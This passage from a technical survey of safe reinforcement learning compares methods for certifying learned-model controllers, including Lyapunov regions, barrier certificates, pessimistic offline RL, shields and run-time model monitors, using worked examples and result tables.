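3. It compares this limit with the current value of v at every point of a grid, and requires a further margin to cover the states between grid points. The largest c for which every grid point with v ≤ c passes gives the certified region.
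4. Among the actions whose worst-case outcome stays in the region, it tries the one with the most uncertain outcome, using the certified policy to reach the right state and to recover afterwards.
5. It adds the result to the data. The uncertainty shrinks, and the agent returns to the first step.

For example, suppose the state is a single number x, the goal is 0, and v is the distance from the goal. The model predicts that each step halves x. Its data are concentrated near the goal, so the error bound grows with distance from the goal and equals 0.2x². The worst-case distance after one step is 0.5|x| + 0.2x², which is less than |x| as long as |x| is below 2.5. If new data halves the error bound, the limit rises to 5.

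Berkenkamp and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the certified region stays inside the true region of attraction throughout learning. This combined claim about the real system depends on the Gaussian process bound's smoothness assumptions, which data cannot confirm.

In a simulated test, the method trained a neural network policy with two layers of 32 neurons to balance a pendulum upright. The motor was too weak to recover from large angles. The rough model assumed too small a mass and no friction, so the initial policy was safe only in a small region. After 50 data points, the certified region was much larger and still inside the true safe region, and the pendulum never fell during learning.

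The experiment has a weaker guarantee than the theorem. The β that the theorem requires would have made learning slow, so the researchers set it to 2. The resulting bound holds with high probability for each individual state, but not for every state at once. The grid also limits the method to systems with few variables.

### Which system a proof covers

Later methods replaced the Gaussian process with models that handle more complicated systems. These methods differ in how they describe the model's error, and therefore in how much they establish about the real system.

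Luo and Ma (2021), in *Learning Barrier Certificates*, train a barrier function, a model and a policy together. Their algorithm, CRABS, searches the certified set for states that have a plausible next state outside the set, and retrains the barrier on those states. While collecting data, the agent tries an exploratory action only if every plausible next state is in the certified set. Otherwise it follows the certified policy.

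CRABS had no safety violations on four pendulum and cart-pole tasks with two to four state variables, although three of the tasks reward the agent for going close to the safety limit. Four other algorithms had many violations. Even on the simple pendulum task, earlier methods needed at least 80 unsafe runs. With a hand-designed barrier instead of the learned one, the agent earned little reward and had many violations.

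This record does not rest on a proof, and Luo and Ma say that they don't aim for an end-to-end guarantee. The search can miss a bad state. The error set is also too small, because it contains only the average predictions of several neural networks trained on the same data, and the true next state will almost never exactly match any of them. Adding a margin of Lε around each prediction would help, but the engineer would still have to justify the value of ε. The networks may agree and all be wrong, for instance if they were trained only on dry roads and the next one is wet.

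Wang and Zhu verify their certificates in *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning by Reachability Analysis over Learned Models*. Their system, VELM, uses a formula fitted to the data as its world model instead of a neural network, which makes it feasible to calculate reachable sets over many steps. It surrounds each prediction with a box of half-width ε, where ε is the largest prediction error in the data so far. It then approximates the neural policy with a simpler controller and adjusts that controller until its reachable set avoids every unsafe state for the whole task. VELM lets the neural policy act only if the entire box around the predicted next state is inside the verified set. Otherwise, the simpler controller takes over.

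If the true next state falls outside the box with probability at most δ at each step, the agent is safe for t steps with probability at least (1 − δ)^t. With δ = 0.001, that is 82% over 200 steps. This guarantee decays at the same rate as the coupling bound because the box can fail at every step. The theorem takes δ as given, and the largest error seen so far doesn't limit the error in states the agent hasn't visited.

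In tests on ten tasks with up to seven state variables, VELM had almost no violations after its first policy, which runs without protection because there is no data yet. It took 99.7% fewer unsafe steps than SPICE, an earlier method that looks only about five steps ahead using a linear approximation of a neural model. VELM also intervened less often on a cart-pole task, overriding the policy on 12% of steps compared with 81% for SPICE. Wang and Zhu tried to include CRABS in the comparison, but it completed only about ten episodes a day.

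*Certifiably Robust Reinforcement Learning through Model-Based Abstract Interpretation* (Yang, Anderson and Chaudhuri, 2023) presents CAROL, a method for proving a lower limit on the agent's expected total reward when an attacker alters its observations within a set range. At each step, the verifier widens the observed state by that range, computes every action the policy might take and every state that might follow, and widens that set of next states by the model's error ε.

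In the paper's small example, the state starts at 1, the policy's action equals the observed state, and each action adds its value to the state. The reward at each step is the state plus the action. Without an attack, the expected reward over two steps is 6. If the attacker can shift each observation by up to 0.5, the verifier proves that the expected reward is at least 4.

The lower limit also depends on how often the model's error bound fails. If the bound fails with probability δ per step, Yang and colleagues subtract (1 − (1 − δ)^T) × C from the limit for a run of T steps, where C depends on the task and its length. They tested CAROL on four simulated walking and running robots and obtained higher certified rewards than two other robust methods. A high certified reward guarantees safety only if the reward penalizes violations heavily enough.

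*Probabilistic reach-avoid for Bayesian neural networks* (Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues, 2024) certifies the probability that an agent reaches a goal without entering an unsafe state on the way. A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights, called the posterior, which describes what the training data leaves uncertain. The method divides the state space into small cells and works backwards from the goal. For each cell, it computes a lower limit on the probability of success from any state in that cell, using the limits already computed for the cells the agent might enter next.

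They tested the method on a simulated puck that had to steer around obstacles in three layouts. Across the layouts, the original policies succeeded in 79% to 82% of runs, but their certified probability of success averaged only about 0.2. The researchers then chose, for each cell, the action with the best certified probability. The new policies succeeded in 94% to 100% of runs, and their average certified probability rose to between 0.60 and 0.79. Certifying a 50-step task took about six hours on 90 processor cores, even though the puck has only four state variables.

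These certificates hold for a particular posterior, so an overconfident model can have a stronger certificate. On one layout, the researchers computed the posterior with two standard methods, variational inference and Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. Variational inference, which tends to underestimate uncertainty, produced a posterior with 5 to 10 times less uncertainty. The average certificate for the original policy was 0.40 with variational inference and 0.21 with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, although the success rates were similar, at 83% and 79%.

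The method also draws new weights at every step of a run, whereas the real system's dynamics don't change from step to step. Suppose a posterior gives the vehicle's deceleration b a mean of 5 m/s² and a standard deviation of 0.5. If the vehicle has one fixed value of b, there is about a 2% chance that it is below 4. If the model draws a new b for each of the 20 steps in a stop, high and low values mostly cancel, so an average as low as 4 is practically impossible in the model, even though the real vehicle could have b = 4.

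| Method | What it establishes | System covered | Tests | Safety in tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process with Lyapunov function | The agent stays in a region and approaches the goal | The true system, if the error bound holds | One simulated pendulum | Never fell |
| CRABS | A search finds no failure of the barrier | The average predictions of several networks | Four pendulum and cart-pole tasks | No violations |
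| VELM | The reachable set avoids unsafe states | A learned formula, plus or minus the largest error seen | Ten control tasks | Almost no violations after the first policy |
| CAROL | A lower limit on reward under altered observations | The learned model plus or minus ε, with a deduction for when that bound fails | Four simulated robots | Tests measured reward, not violations |
| Bayesian neural network | A lower limit on the probability of reaching the goal safely | The network's posterior | Three obstacle layouts | 94% to 100% of runs succeeded |

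CRABS and VELM, the two methods with the fewest violations on several tasks, base their error sets on agreement between networks or on past errors. Their results are good evidence about those tasks, but they don't justify the same confidence in a system where violations would be too harmful to test safety by counting them.

Prashant and Easwaran (2026), in *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees*, argue that learning an accurate model becomes infeasible in complex environments, so they build probabilistic barrier functions from sampled runs of the policy instead. The safety guarantee then doesn't depend on a learned model's accuracy, but the sampled runs must be representative of those the agent will have in deployment.

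### Pessimism without a certificate

In offline reinforcement learning, an agent learns from a fixed set of recordings and can't try anything new, so it can't discover where its model is wrong. A common remedy is pessimism, which makes the agent expect worse results where the model is uncertain. Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, subtract a penalty from the reward:

r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) − λu(s, a)

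Here u(s, a) estimates the model's error and λ sets the size of the penalty. If u is never smaller than the true error and λ is large enough, a policy's penalised return in the model is never higher than its true return in the world.

The proof adds up the effect of each wrong prediction. An error at one step changes the expected value of what follows by at most the error times the largest possible value. The total depends only on the states the policy visits in the model, so the agent can compute it without taking any real action.

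This would limit the risk of a violation if the reward were −1 for a violation, which ends the run, and 0 otherwise. Ignoring discounting, the true risk would then be at most the risk in the model plus the sum of the model's errors along the way. For the delivery robot's 100-step plan with one step in the shortcut, this gives about the same limit as the coupling argument, 6%. With 60 steps in the shortcut, the errors add up to about 3, so the bound is useless.

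In practice, nobody has a u that is guaranteed to be large enough. Yu and colleagues train several networks that each predict the next state and a standard deviation, and use the largest standard deviation as u. They acknowledge that this estimate "lacks theoretical guarantees" and choose λ by trial. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), methods of this kind typically measure how much the networks disagree, which has the same weakness as the error set in CRABS.

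The penalty still improves performance. MOPO scored higher than MBPO, the unpenalised method it builds on, on 11 of 12 standard combinations of simulated robot and dataset. On the other, the penalty lowered the score from 56 to 24. In another test, the methods had to train a four-legged robot to run at a 30-degree angle, using recordings of a robot learning to run straight ahead. MOPO's average return was 2,531 and MBPO's was 14.

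MOReL, which Kidambi and colleagues proposed in the same year, instead ends an imagined run when the uncertainty at a state exceeds a threshold, so the agent learns to avoid such states. MOPO lets an agent cross an uncertain area briefly if the reward beyond is high enough. This can improve performance, but a large enough reward can outweigh any finite penalty for risk. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) applies MOPO's penalty to policies for real robots.

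*Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* (Latyshev, Gorbov and Panov, 2025) presents SPOWL, an agent that uses a cautious policy as a fallback. SPOWL follows a plan from its world model only if it estimates that the plan's first action will lead to at least as much reward as the cautious policy's action and no more violations. It had almost no violations on a range of simulated tasks, but the estimates it uses to choose between plan and policy are learned, with no bound on their error.

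### Small policy updates

Another approach limits how far the policy can move from the data. *Deep SPI* (Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke, 2025) extends safe policy improvement to agents that learn a world model from images while they act. Earlier versions of the method needed enough data on every action in every state, which is impossible when the states are images.

Their theory allows each update to multiply the probability of any action by a factor between 2 − C and C, where C is slightly above 1. With C = 1.05, if the old policy chose an action 10% of the time, the new one can choose it 9.5% to 10.5% of the time. The new policy therefore visits much the same situations as the old one, so the model's average error on the old policy's data remains informative and a worst-case bound over all states is no longer necessary.

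If an update improves the policy's return in the model by some amount, the theory guarantees that it improves the return in the world by at least that amount minus

ζ = T × m × ( 1/(1/D − γ) + 1/(1 − γ) )

T is the average length of an episode under the old policy, m combines the model's average errors in predicting rewards and next states, γ is the discount factor, and D is the largest factor by which the update raises any action's probability. With γ = 0.9, T = 50 and m = 0.001, ζ is about 1.5 for D = 1.05 and 6 for D = 1.1. It grows without limit as D approaches 1/γ, which is about 1.11 in this case. With γ = 0.99, D must stay below about 1.01, so an update can raise an action's probability by only about 1% of its current value.

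Suppose the delivery robot from the earlier sections takes the shortcut at a junction 2% of the time, and its model predicts a high reward there. With updates this small (C = 1.05), the robot needs about 70 of them to raise that rate to 60%. It collects new data and corrects its model after each update, so it would probably discover the forklifts long before it used the shortcut regularly, though it would still have to encounter them first.

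The practical algorithm, DeepSPI, replaces the strict limit with the clipping rule from PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm. Clipping removes the incentive to move an action's probability outside the allowed range, but it can't guarantee that the probability stays there. On 57 Atari games with added randomness, DeepSPI performed as well as PPO or better, and it predicted transitions more accurately than a similar method without the restriction. The theorem about improvement inside a world model applies most directly to a variant called DreamSPI, which trains its policy on runs simulated by the world model. DreamSPI learned sensible behaviour in several games, but its median score was lower than those of the standard methods.

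In this line of work, a new policy is "safe" if its return is not substantially lower than the old one's, even if the agent still commits violations. If the old policy collides once a day, a new policy that collides just as often can pass. A policy that collides twice a day but delivers more parcels even counts as an improvement if the reward doesn't count collisions. To turn the guarantee into a safety claim, the engineer would have to include violations in the return, start from a policy whose violation rate is already acceptable, and keep the total permitted loss small across all updates.

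## Shields computed from known and learned models

CRABS and VELM, from the previous section, let a certified policy overrule a risky one. A shield makes this kind of override the main safeguard, whatever the policy. At each step it compares the policy's proposed action with the actions that a model shows to be safe, and blocks or replaces any other. If S(π) is the policy π with its actions filtered by the shield S, the claim to prove is

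Safe(S(π), g) for every policy π and every g in E

This claim holds for all policies, so the policy can be a neural network of any size and can still be learning. For the vehicle approaching the wall, a shield can leave any policy in control while full braking would still stop the vehicle in time, and brake when one more step would make that impossible. With the error set b ≥ 3.8, the shield takes over a little more than 13.2 m from the wall at 10 m/s. An engineer can prove that this works without examining the policy, but still has to verify the shield and show that the real brakes belong to the error set.

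### A game against the environment

Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, compute a shield in four steps:

1. Engineers write an abstraction of the environment, a finite model that lists what could happen after each action, without probabilities. It can leave out anything that doesn't affect safety.
2. They translate the safety specification into an automaton, which keeps track of the relevant history and enters an error state when the agent breaks a rule.
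3. They combine the two into a game. The agent chooses actions, and an imaginary opponent chooses any outcome that the abstraction allows. An algorithm works backwards from the error state to find the winning region, the states from which the agent can avoid an error forever.
4. The shield allows an action only if every possible outcome is in the winning region.

One example is a 100-litre hot-water tank that must never overflow or run dry. An open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres per second, and users draw off 0 to 1. To limit wear, the valve must stay in each new setting for at least three seconds. The resulting game has 602 states.

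A smaller tank can be solved by hand. Suppose the level must stay between 1 and 6 litres and the valve must keep each new setting for at least two seconds. Each second, the level rises by 0, 1 or 2 litres if the valve is open and falls by 0 or 1 if it is closed.

If the valve is locked open at 5 or 6 litres, the agent has lost, because the next second could add 2 litres. It has also lost if the valve is locked closed at 1 litre, because the tank could run dry. The shield must therefore prevent the agent from opening the valve at 3 litres or more, since the level could reach 5 with the valve still locked open. Similarly, it must prevent the agent from closing the valve at 2 litres or less. The agent can safely leave the valve as it is in both cases, so no further states are lost and the calculation ends.

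| Level | If the valve is closed, the agent may | If the valve is open, the agent may |
|---|---|---|
| 1 litre | only open it | only leave it open |
| 2 litres | open it or leave it closed | only leave it open |
| 3 or 4 litres | only leave it closed | close it or leave it open |
| 5 or 6 litres | only leave it closed | only close it |

In the full-size tank, the shield never opens the valve above 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow could add 6 litres.

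### The theorem and its assumption

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that if the starting state is in the winning region and the environment does only what the abstraction allows, an active shield prevents any policy from breaking the specification and always leaves the agent at least one action. They also prove that the shield interferes as little as possible, blocking an action only if, in some environment that fits the abstraction and the history so far, the agent might then break the specification whatever it did next.

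The abstraction is an error set of possible outcomes rather than distances, and the theorem assumes that it covers everything the real environment can do. It can be crude, since including outcomes that never happen only makes the shield more restrictive. But the guarantee no longer holds if the abstraction omits an outcome that does happen. The game counts any event outside the abstraction as a win for the agent, so the shield allows every action from then on, and engineers would need a separate monitor to alert them.

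### Before or after the learner

A shield placed before the learner gives it a list of safe actions to choose from. A shield placed after the learner replaces unsafe choices, so it also works with a finished policy that nobody can modify.

When a shield replaces an unsafe action during training, designers can penalize the learner for proposing that action, which discourages it but doesn't guarantee that the final policy will avoid it. Or they can assign the replacement's reward to the unsafe action, but then the learner has no reason to stop proposing it. Either way, the shield has to stay on after training.

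Alshiekh and colleagues computed shields for two grid worlds and a simulated car, each in two seconds or less. The shielded car never crashed, while the unshielded one was still crashing at the end of training. They also tested a shield on Seaquest, an Atari game in which a submarine must surface before its oxygen runs out. The agent's only input was the screen, but the researchers gave the shield the submarine's depth, oxygen level and number of rescued divers directly from the game simulator. A shield on a real robot would have to estimate such quantities from sensors.

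### Shields that allow some risk

The original kind of shield blocks any action that could lead to a violation, however unlikely. If every action carries some risk, no such shield exists. Probabilistic shields instead allow actions whose risk is below a threshold. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) uses a version that allows an action if the agent could then stay safe for the next h steps with probability at least 1 − θ by making the safest choices. If no action meets this condition, the shield allows those whose probability of staying safe is within a small margin κ of the best available. In this fallback mode, the shield still blocks actions but no longer keeps the risk below θ.

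Even when every action passes the shield's check, the total risk can exceed the limit. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three stages that each carry a 10% risk of failure. The agent can avoid the first two risks but not the third. Suppose the limit is 20%. If the agent takes the first risk and avoids the second, it fails with probability 1 − 0.9², or 19%, so the shield allows the first risk. At the second stage, the shield ignores the risk already taken, calculates 19% again, and allows the second risk too. An agent that takes both risks fails with probability 1 − 0.9³, or 27%.

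Remembering past risks doesn't fully solve the problem. Heck and colleagues prove that no probabilistic shield can both enforce the limit on every policy and leave every safe policy alone. Suppose a robot is equally likely to be sent to aisle A or aisle B, and in each aisle it can take either a safe route or a shortcut that always ends in a crash. If the limit is a 50% chance of a crash, a policy that takes the shortcut in only one aisle is within the limit, but one that takes it in both always crashes. When the robot proposes the shortcut in aisle A, the shield has no information about what it would have done in aisle B. The shield must either allow the shortcut in both aisles, which lets through the policy that always crashes, or block it in at least one, which interferes with a policy that is within the limit.

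A shield can still enforce the limit if it has a fixed set of allowed risks, such as only the shortcut in aisle A. Heck and colleagues build such shields while the agent runs. The shield blocks each risky choice the first time the agent proposes it, then allows it in later episodes if the total worst-case risk stays within the limit. The table compares this online shield with the original kind and with a common threshold shield, which allows only actions that are at most slightly riskier than the safest one. The agents in these tests pursued reward and ignored safety.

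| Task | Limit on failure probability | Failure with no shield | Original shield: failures / actions allowed | Threshold shield: failures / actions allowed | Online shield: failures / actions allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slippery corridor | 10% | 12.5% | 0% / 2% | 0% / 2% | 10% / 20% |
| Power management | 1% | 47.9% | 0% / 77% | 47.9% / 100% | 1% / 79% |
| Drone delivery, small map | 20% | 24.0% | 0% / 21% | 24.0% / 100% | 16% / 54% |
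| Drone delivery, large map | 20% | 91.2% | 0% / 16% | 13.9% / 92% | 20% / 73% |

The threshold shield did best on the large drone map, but on two other tasks it blocked nothing and the agent exceeded the limit. In the corridor, the original shield overrode 98% of the agent's choices to prevent failures that the specification partly allowed.

Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, avoid the dilemma by making the agent allocate its risk in advance. The agent starts with a risk budget equal to the limit. With each action, it assigns a budget to every possible next state, and the expected budget after the step must not exceed the current one. Before chance picks an aisle, the robot could assign a budget of 100% to aisle A and 0% to aisle B, which averages to the permitted 50%. The researchers prove that this shield enforces the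 limit and that, for every safe policy, it allows one that earns nearly as much reward.

### Shields from estimated probabilities

The results of Heck and colleagues require exact transition probabilities. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues also prove their theorem for probability intervals estimated from data. They sample every action in every state, compute Clopper–Pearson intervals, and require the budget rule to hold for the worst-case probabilities in those intervals. If all the true probabilities lie in their intervals, every policy that follows the shield's rules meets the limit in the real environment. In their experiments, the intervals had a joint confidence level of 95%, so the overall bound on the probability of a violation is the limit plus 5 percentage points.

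This is a combined claim that covers all policies at once, but its assumptions are demanding. The engineer must know either which transitions are possible or a minimum probability for every possible transition, and must have a simulator or earlier data from which to sample dangerous actions. The intervals must also be narrow enough for a shield to exist. For the warehouse robot with 10,000 recorded crossings, the worst-case collision risk per shift was 9% with Hoeffding intervals and 1.2% with Clopper–Pearson intervals. If the limit is 5% and the robot has no safer way to cross, a shield exists only with the Clopper–Pearson intervals.

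The researchers tested two versions each of a media-streaming task, a grid world and Pacman, using 10 to 20,000 samples per action in each state. The agents met the safety limit whenever the researchers could build interval-based shields. With shields that treated the estimated probabilities as exact, agents earned high rewards but often missed the limit when samples were small or moderate. Each evaluation used only 15 episodes, so the theorem is stronger evidence than these measurements that the interval-based shields keep agents within the limit.

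*Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen, 2026) builds a threshold shield from a fixed dataset. The shield adds a safety requirement to safe policy improvement, which otherwise compares only returns. In most of the paper's tests, the shield prevented the method from producing unsafe policies. However, it does not account for past risks, so it has the weakness shown in the three-stage example.

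In *Learning-Based Shielding for Safe Autonomy under Unknown Dynamics* (2024), Reed and Lahijanian learn the dynamics of systems with continuous states using deep kernel learning, which combines a neural network with a Gaussian process. They convert the learned model and its uncertainty into a finite model with probability intervals and compute the largest set of safe policies for it. They test the method on several nonlinear systems, including a spacecraft with many state variables.

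### Learning the shield while acting

If no data exists beforehand, the agent has to collect it while the shield is still uncertain. Brorholt and colleagues update the intervals and recompute the shield every 1,000 episodes. At first almost every action looks unsafe, so the shield stops the agent from collecting the data that would show which actions are safe. They therefore let the agent ignore the shield on 5% of its steps and choose at random from all actions. This helped the agent find better routes on some tasks, but the shield doesn't protect it throughout training.

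Worst-case intervals didn't always produce the safest policy either. In an aircraft collision-avoidance task, the agent first found an imperfect route. As it collected more data there, the route came to look safer than barely explored alternatives, so the shield kept the agent on it.

The shield's effect also depends on how many steps ahead it calculates risk. In one task, the agent chooses between two roads and follows its choice for 100 steps. One road is safe, and the other gives more reward but the agent may slip into danger. With a horizon of 75 steps or fewer, the agent took the dangerous road and 40.1% of its episodes were unsafe, the same share as without a shield. With a horizon of 100 steps or more, it took the safe road and had no unsafe episodes.

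In another task, the agent earns rewards near a gravity well that can pull it in. Lengthening the horizon from 6 to 100 steps cut the share of unsafe episodes from 47.1% to 4.0%, but also cut the reward from 24.6 to 8.3. With a shield computed from the exact probabilities, 4.5% of episodes were unsafe and the reward was 19.9, so much of the lost reward was due to uncertainty in the learned model. The default method for computing the intervals in these tests has no guarantee for finite data, so the results are only measurements.

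### Shielding with imagined runs

A table of states and probabilities is impractical for an agent that sees images. *Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2023) therefore uses a neural world model. The method requires only that someone has labelled the unsafe states. The agent learns a world model (DreamerV3), a task policy trained to maximize reward, and a backup policy trained to avoid safety violations.

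Before each action, the shield samples 512 imagined runs that begin with the proposed action and continue with the task policy. Each lasts 15 steps, and another learned network estimates the danger beyond that, up to step 30. The researchers want the agent to stay safe over those 30 steps with probability at least 0.9. To allow for an estimation error ε of 0.09, the shield accepts the action only if at least 99% of the imagined runs (507 of 512) are safe. Otherwise, the backup policy acts.

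The guarantee divides ε between sampling error and model error. To keep the total error within ε with probability at least 1 − δ, the shield needs

m ≥ (2/ε²) × log(2/δ)

imagined runs. With m = 512 and ε = 0.09, δ is about 0.25, so the formula guarantees each estimate with only 75% confidence. For 99%, the shield would need about 1,300 runs.

The condition on the model is much harder to meet. *Leveraging Approximate Model-based Shielding for Probabilistic Safety Guarantees in Continuous Environments* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2024) states it in terms of Kullback–Leibler divergence, another measure of how much two distributions differ. The model's divergence from the true dynamics must be at most ε²/2n² in every state, where n is the number of steps. This implies a total variation distance of at most ε/2n, which is 0.0015 for 30 steps. The 2023 paper has a similar condition and calculates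 how much data a table of probabilities would need to meet it. Even in a grid world with four possible next cells, each action would need more than ten million trials in each cell. Training DreamerV3 reduces a related error, but nobody has shown that the model meets the condition on Atari games.

Each check also covers only the next 30 steps. If each successive 30-step stretch carried the full 10% risk, the agent would have a 65% chance of a violation within 300 steps.

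On five Atari games, the shield reduced violations over ten million training steps compared with unshielded DreamerV3, by amounts ranging from 21% on Enduro to 97% on Kung-Fu Master. Scores were about the same or better. On Seaquest, violations fell from 73,641 to 40,147. The earlier shield of Alshiekh and colleagues allowed no violations on that game, but it received the exact state and enforced only rules about surfacing, whereas the later specification also forbids being hit. The 2023 results come from a single training run per game.

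The 2024 paper tests the method in Safety Gym, where simulated vehicles must reach goals while avoiding hazards. The task policy kept steering towards a hazard while the backup policy kept braking, so control could pass back and forth between them without the vehicle making progress. The researchers therefore also penalised the task policy for predicted violations. The table compares shielded agents trained with three versions of this penalty and an agent that uses a penalty but no shield. Results are averaged over five training runs.

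| Task | Violations, penalty only | Violations, shield and penalty | Return, penalty only | Return, shield and penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | 24,996 | 9,354 to 13,937 | 19.2 | 17.3 to 18.2 |
| PointGoal2 | 52,157 | 29,720 to 30,839 | 15.8 | 9.2 to 10.6 |
| CarGoal1 | 28,639 | 11,423 to 14,500 | 11.2 | 5.9 to 8.9 |

The shield roughly halved the violations but considerably reduced return on the two harder tasks. Thousands of violations may be acceptable in simulation but would not be on a physical robot.

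### When the shield's model is wrong

Verifying a shield instead of a policy makes the most sense when the dynamics that matter for safety are much simpler than the policy. Engineers can test brakes and pumps thoroughly and reuse the evidence for every policy they train. But an error in the model affects all those policies, including ones that would have been safe without the shield.

Suppose the small tank's real inflow is 3 litres per second and nobody is drawing water. When the level is 1 litre, the shield forces the agent to open the valve. The level reaches 4 litres after one second and would reach 7 after two, so the agent must either let the tank overflow or break the rule about changing the valve. Leaving the valve closed would have broken no rule.

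A shield that interferes as little as possible also lets the agent go up to the limit of the model's safe region. A cautious policy that brakes 20 m from the wall never relies on the shield and stops safely even on a wet road. A policy rewarded for speed may learn to rely on the shield to brake at the last moment. On the wet road, where b is 3 m/s², a vehicle that starts braking 13.2 m from the wall hits it at about 4.6 m/s. Engineers can add a safety margin, but every extra metre restricts all policies on all roads.

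A shield is more likely to accept a dangerous action if it depends on the same learned model as the policy. In Goodall and Belardinelli's work, the task policy trains on runs simulated by DreamerV3, and the shield tests the policy on runs simulated by the same model. If the model wrongly predicts that a dangerous manoeuvre is safe and earns a high reward, training reinforces the manoeuvre and the shield accepts it. A shield with a separate model, built from different data or from physics, would be less likely to make the same error.

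The backup policy also needs separate evidence that it is safe. Goodall and Belardinelli train theirs from scratch alongside the other components, and acknowledge that there are few guarantees early in training. When the shield rejects an action, the agent is safe only if the backup policy has already learned to handle that situation. The shield doesn't check this, because its imagined runs follow the task policy.

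*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) presents a shield that checks a backup policy prepared in advance. The shield uses a Gaussian process to calculate where the system could go and certifies that the backup policy could recover from there with high probability, which gives a lower bound on the probability of staying safe. The method takes a lot of computation with more than about 20 variables, and it can handle moving obstacles only if engineers already know how they move.

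## Monitoring the model at run time

A shield protects the agent only while the environment does what the shield's model allows, and it gives no warning when that stops being true. Engineers can add a model monitor, a check that runs while the agent acts and compares what happened with what the model allowed. For a model with error bound ε, the check after each step is

‖s(t+1) − f̂(s(t), a(t))‖ ≤ ε

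If the sensors are accurate and the inequality fails once, the model claim is false. No number of passed checks can prove the claim, but a failed check may come early enough for the agent to respond.

### Several candidate models

In *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning*, Fulton and Platzer (2019) write each model as a control program and differential equations for the physical motion. The control program defines which actions the agent may take in each situation. For example, it might let a car accelerate only if enough room remains to brake afterwards. The theorem prover KeYmaera X checks a proof that the permitted actions keep the system safe if the equations hold.

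A tool called ModelPlex derives two run-time checks from the proved model. The controller monitor checks whether the control program permits a proposed action. The model monitor checks whether the change of state measured by the sensors is consistent with the model's equations.

The agent starts with a finite set of such models and repeats three steps:

1. It discards every model whose model monitor rejects the latest change of state.
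2. It finds the actions that pass the controller monitors of all the remaining models.
3. A reinforcement learning algorithm chooses one of these actions.

Suppose the candidates for the vehicle's braking deceleration b are 5, 4 and 3 m/s². At 10 m/s, the vehicle must at first allow for the weakest brakes, 3 m/s², and start braking 16.7 m from the wall. If it taps the brakes earlier and measures 4 m/s², the model monitors eliminate the other two candidates. At 10 m/s, it can then wait until it is 12.5 m from the wall.

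Fulton and Platzer prove that the agent never enters an unsafe state if at least one candidate model is accurate. An accurate candidate has a safety proof, and the real environment follows its equations whenever the agent takes an action that the candidate's control program permits. The agent doesn't need to know which candidate is accurate. An accurate candidate's model monitor never rejects a real change of state, so the agent never discards that candidate, and every action the agent takes must pass the candidate's controller monitor. This is a combined claim, and its error set is a list of models that shrinks as the agent acts.

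The theorem also assumes that some action always passes every controller monitor. This assumption may fail if, for example, one candidate requires braking for the car ahead and another forbids it because of a car close behind.

If no candidate is accurate, the theorem guarantees nothing. Suppose b is really 2 m/s². The vehicle starts braking at 16.7 m, the model monitors reject all three candidates, and it hits the wall at 5.8 m/s. The published algorithm has no special rule for an empty set of candidates, so it permits every action once no controller monitors remain. Engineers would have to add a fallback.

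The agent can discard wrong candidates faster by choosing actions for which the models predict different results, as the vehicle does when it taps the brakes. If there is always an action that exposes each wrong candidate and is safe under all the remaining candidates, the probability that any wrong candidate survives tends to zero.

In a simulated cruise-control task, an unknown factor, which could change between episodes, multiplied the car's acceleration relative to the car ahead. The algorithm had no safety violations in 1,000 training episodes, while an earlier method crashed 204 times. The candidate models included the true model by design, so the experiment doesn't show how often engineers would write a correct one. To help engineers, Fulton and Platzer provide automatic changes that update a model and its proof together, such as adding a disturbance to the equations or making a stationary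 obstacle move in a circle.

### Bounds that tighten with evidence

A list of candidates is an awkward way to describe a quantity that could take any value in a range. In *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) instead prove safety for any valid bounds on the unknown quantities and let the agent tighten those bounds while it runs.

In one of their examples, a train's actual acceleration is θu + φ, where u is the commanded acceleration and θ and φ are unknown. If the strongest braking command is 5 m/s², θ is at least 0.6 and φ is at most 0.2, full braking slows the train by at least 0.6 × 5 − 0.2 = 2.8 m/s², so it can stop from 10 m/s within 17.9 m. If measurements tighten the bounds to at least 0.8 for θ and at most 0.1 for φ, the guaranteed braking rises to 3.9 m/s² and the distance falls to 12.8 m. The proof requires that better bounds never turn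 a state the shield classified as safe into an unsafe one.

The measurements contain random noise, so the agent computes bounds that hold with a chosen probability, and the resulting safety guarantee is also probabilistic. Engineers specify which calculations the agent may use and must prove each one sound before the train runs.

Another version applies the Lipschitz assumption to the track's slope, so it can handle a slope that varies. If gravity adds at most 0.1 m/s² at the current position, and that amount changes by at most 0.01 m/s² per metre, then gravity adds at most 0.6 m/s² fifty metres ahead. A short, steep section that breaks the assumption could still cause an accident.

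### A proved model and an incomplete simulator

Prebet and colleagues used ModelPlex to turn their proof about cars on a highway into a controller monitor for a neural network that makes a car brake, accelerate or keep its speed. They tested the network in three setups: alone, with a backup controller that took over when the network's choice failed the monitor's check, and with a shield that offered the network only provably safe choices. Each result comes from 1,000 simulations.

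| Traffic | Network alone: crashes / reward | With backup controller: crashes / reward | With shield: crashes / reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator's default | 0% / 17.6 | 0% / 16.7 | 0% / 17.6 |
| Other cars brake more often | 99.6% / 5.4 | 0% / 16.5 | 0% / 16.5 |

In the default traffic, the network looked safe without any protection. The researchers then searched all its inputs for choices that the proof didn't permit. In 3.6 hours, they found 14,917 regions of such inputs, and simulated runs based on them included 538 crashes. The problem hadn't shown up in the default traffic because the simulator's other cars, which follow a model of traffic congestion, rarely or never brake.

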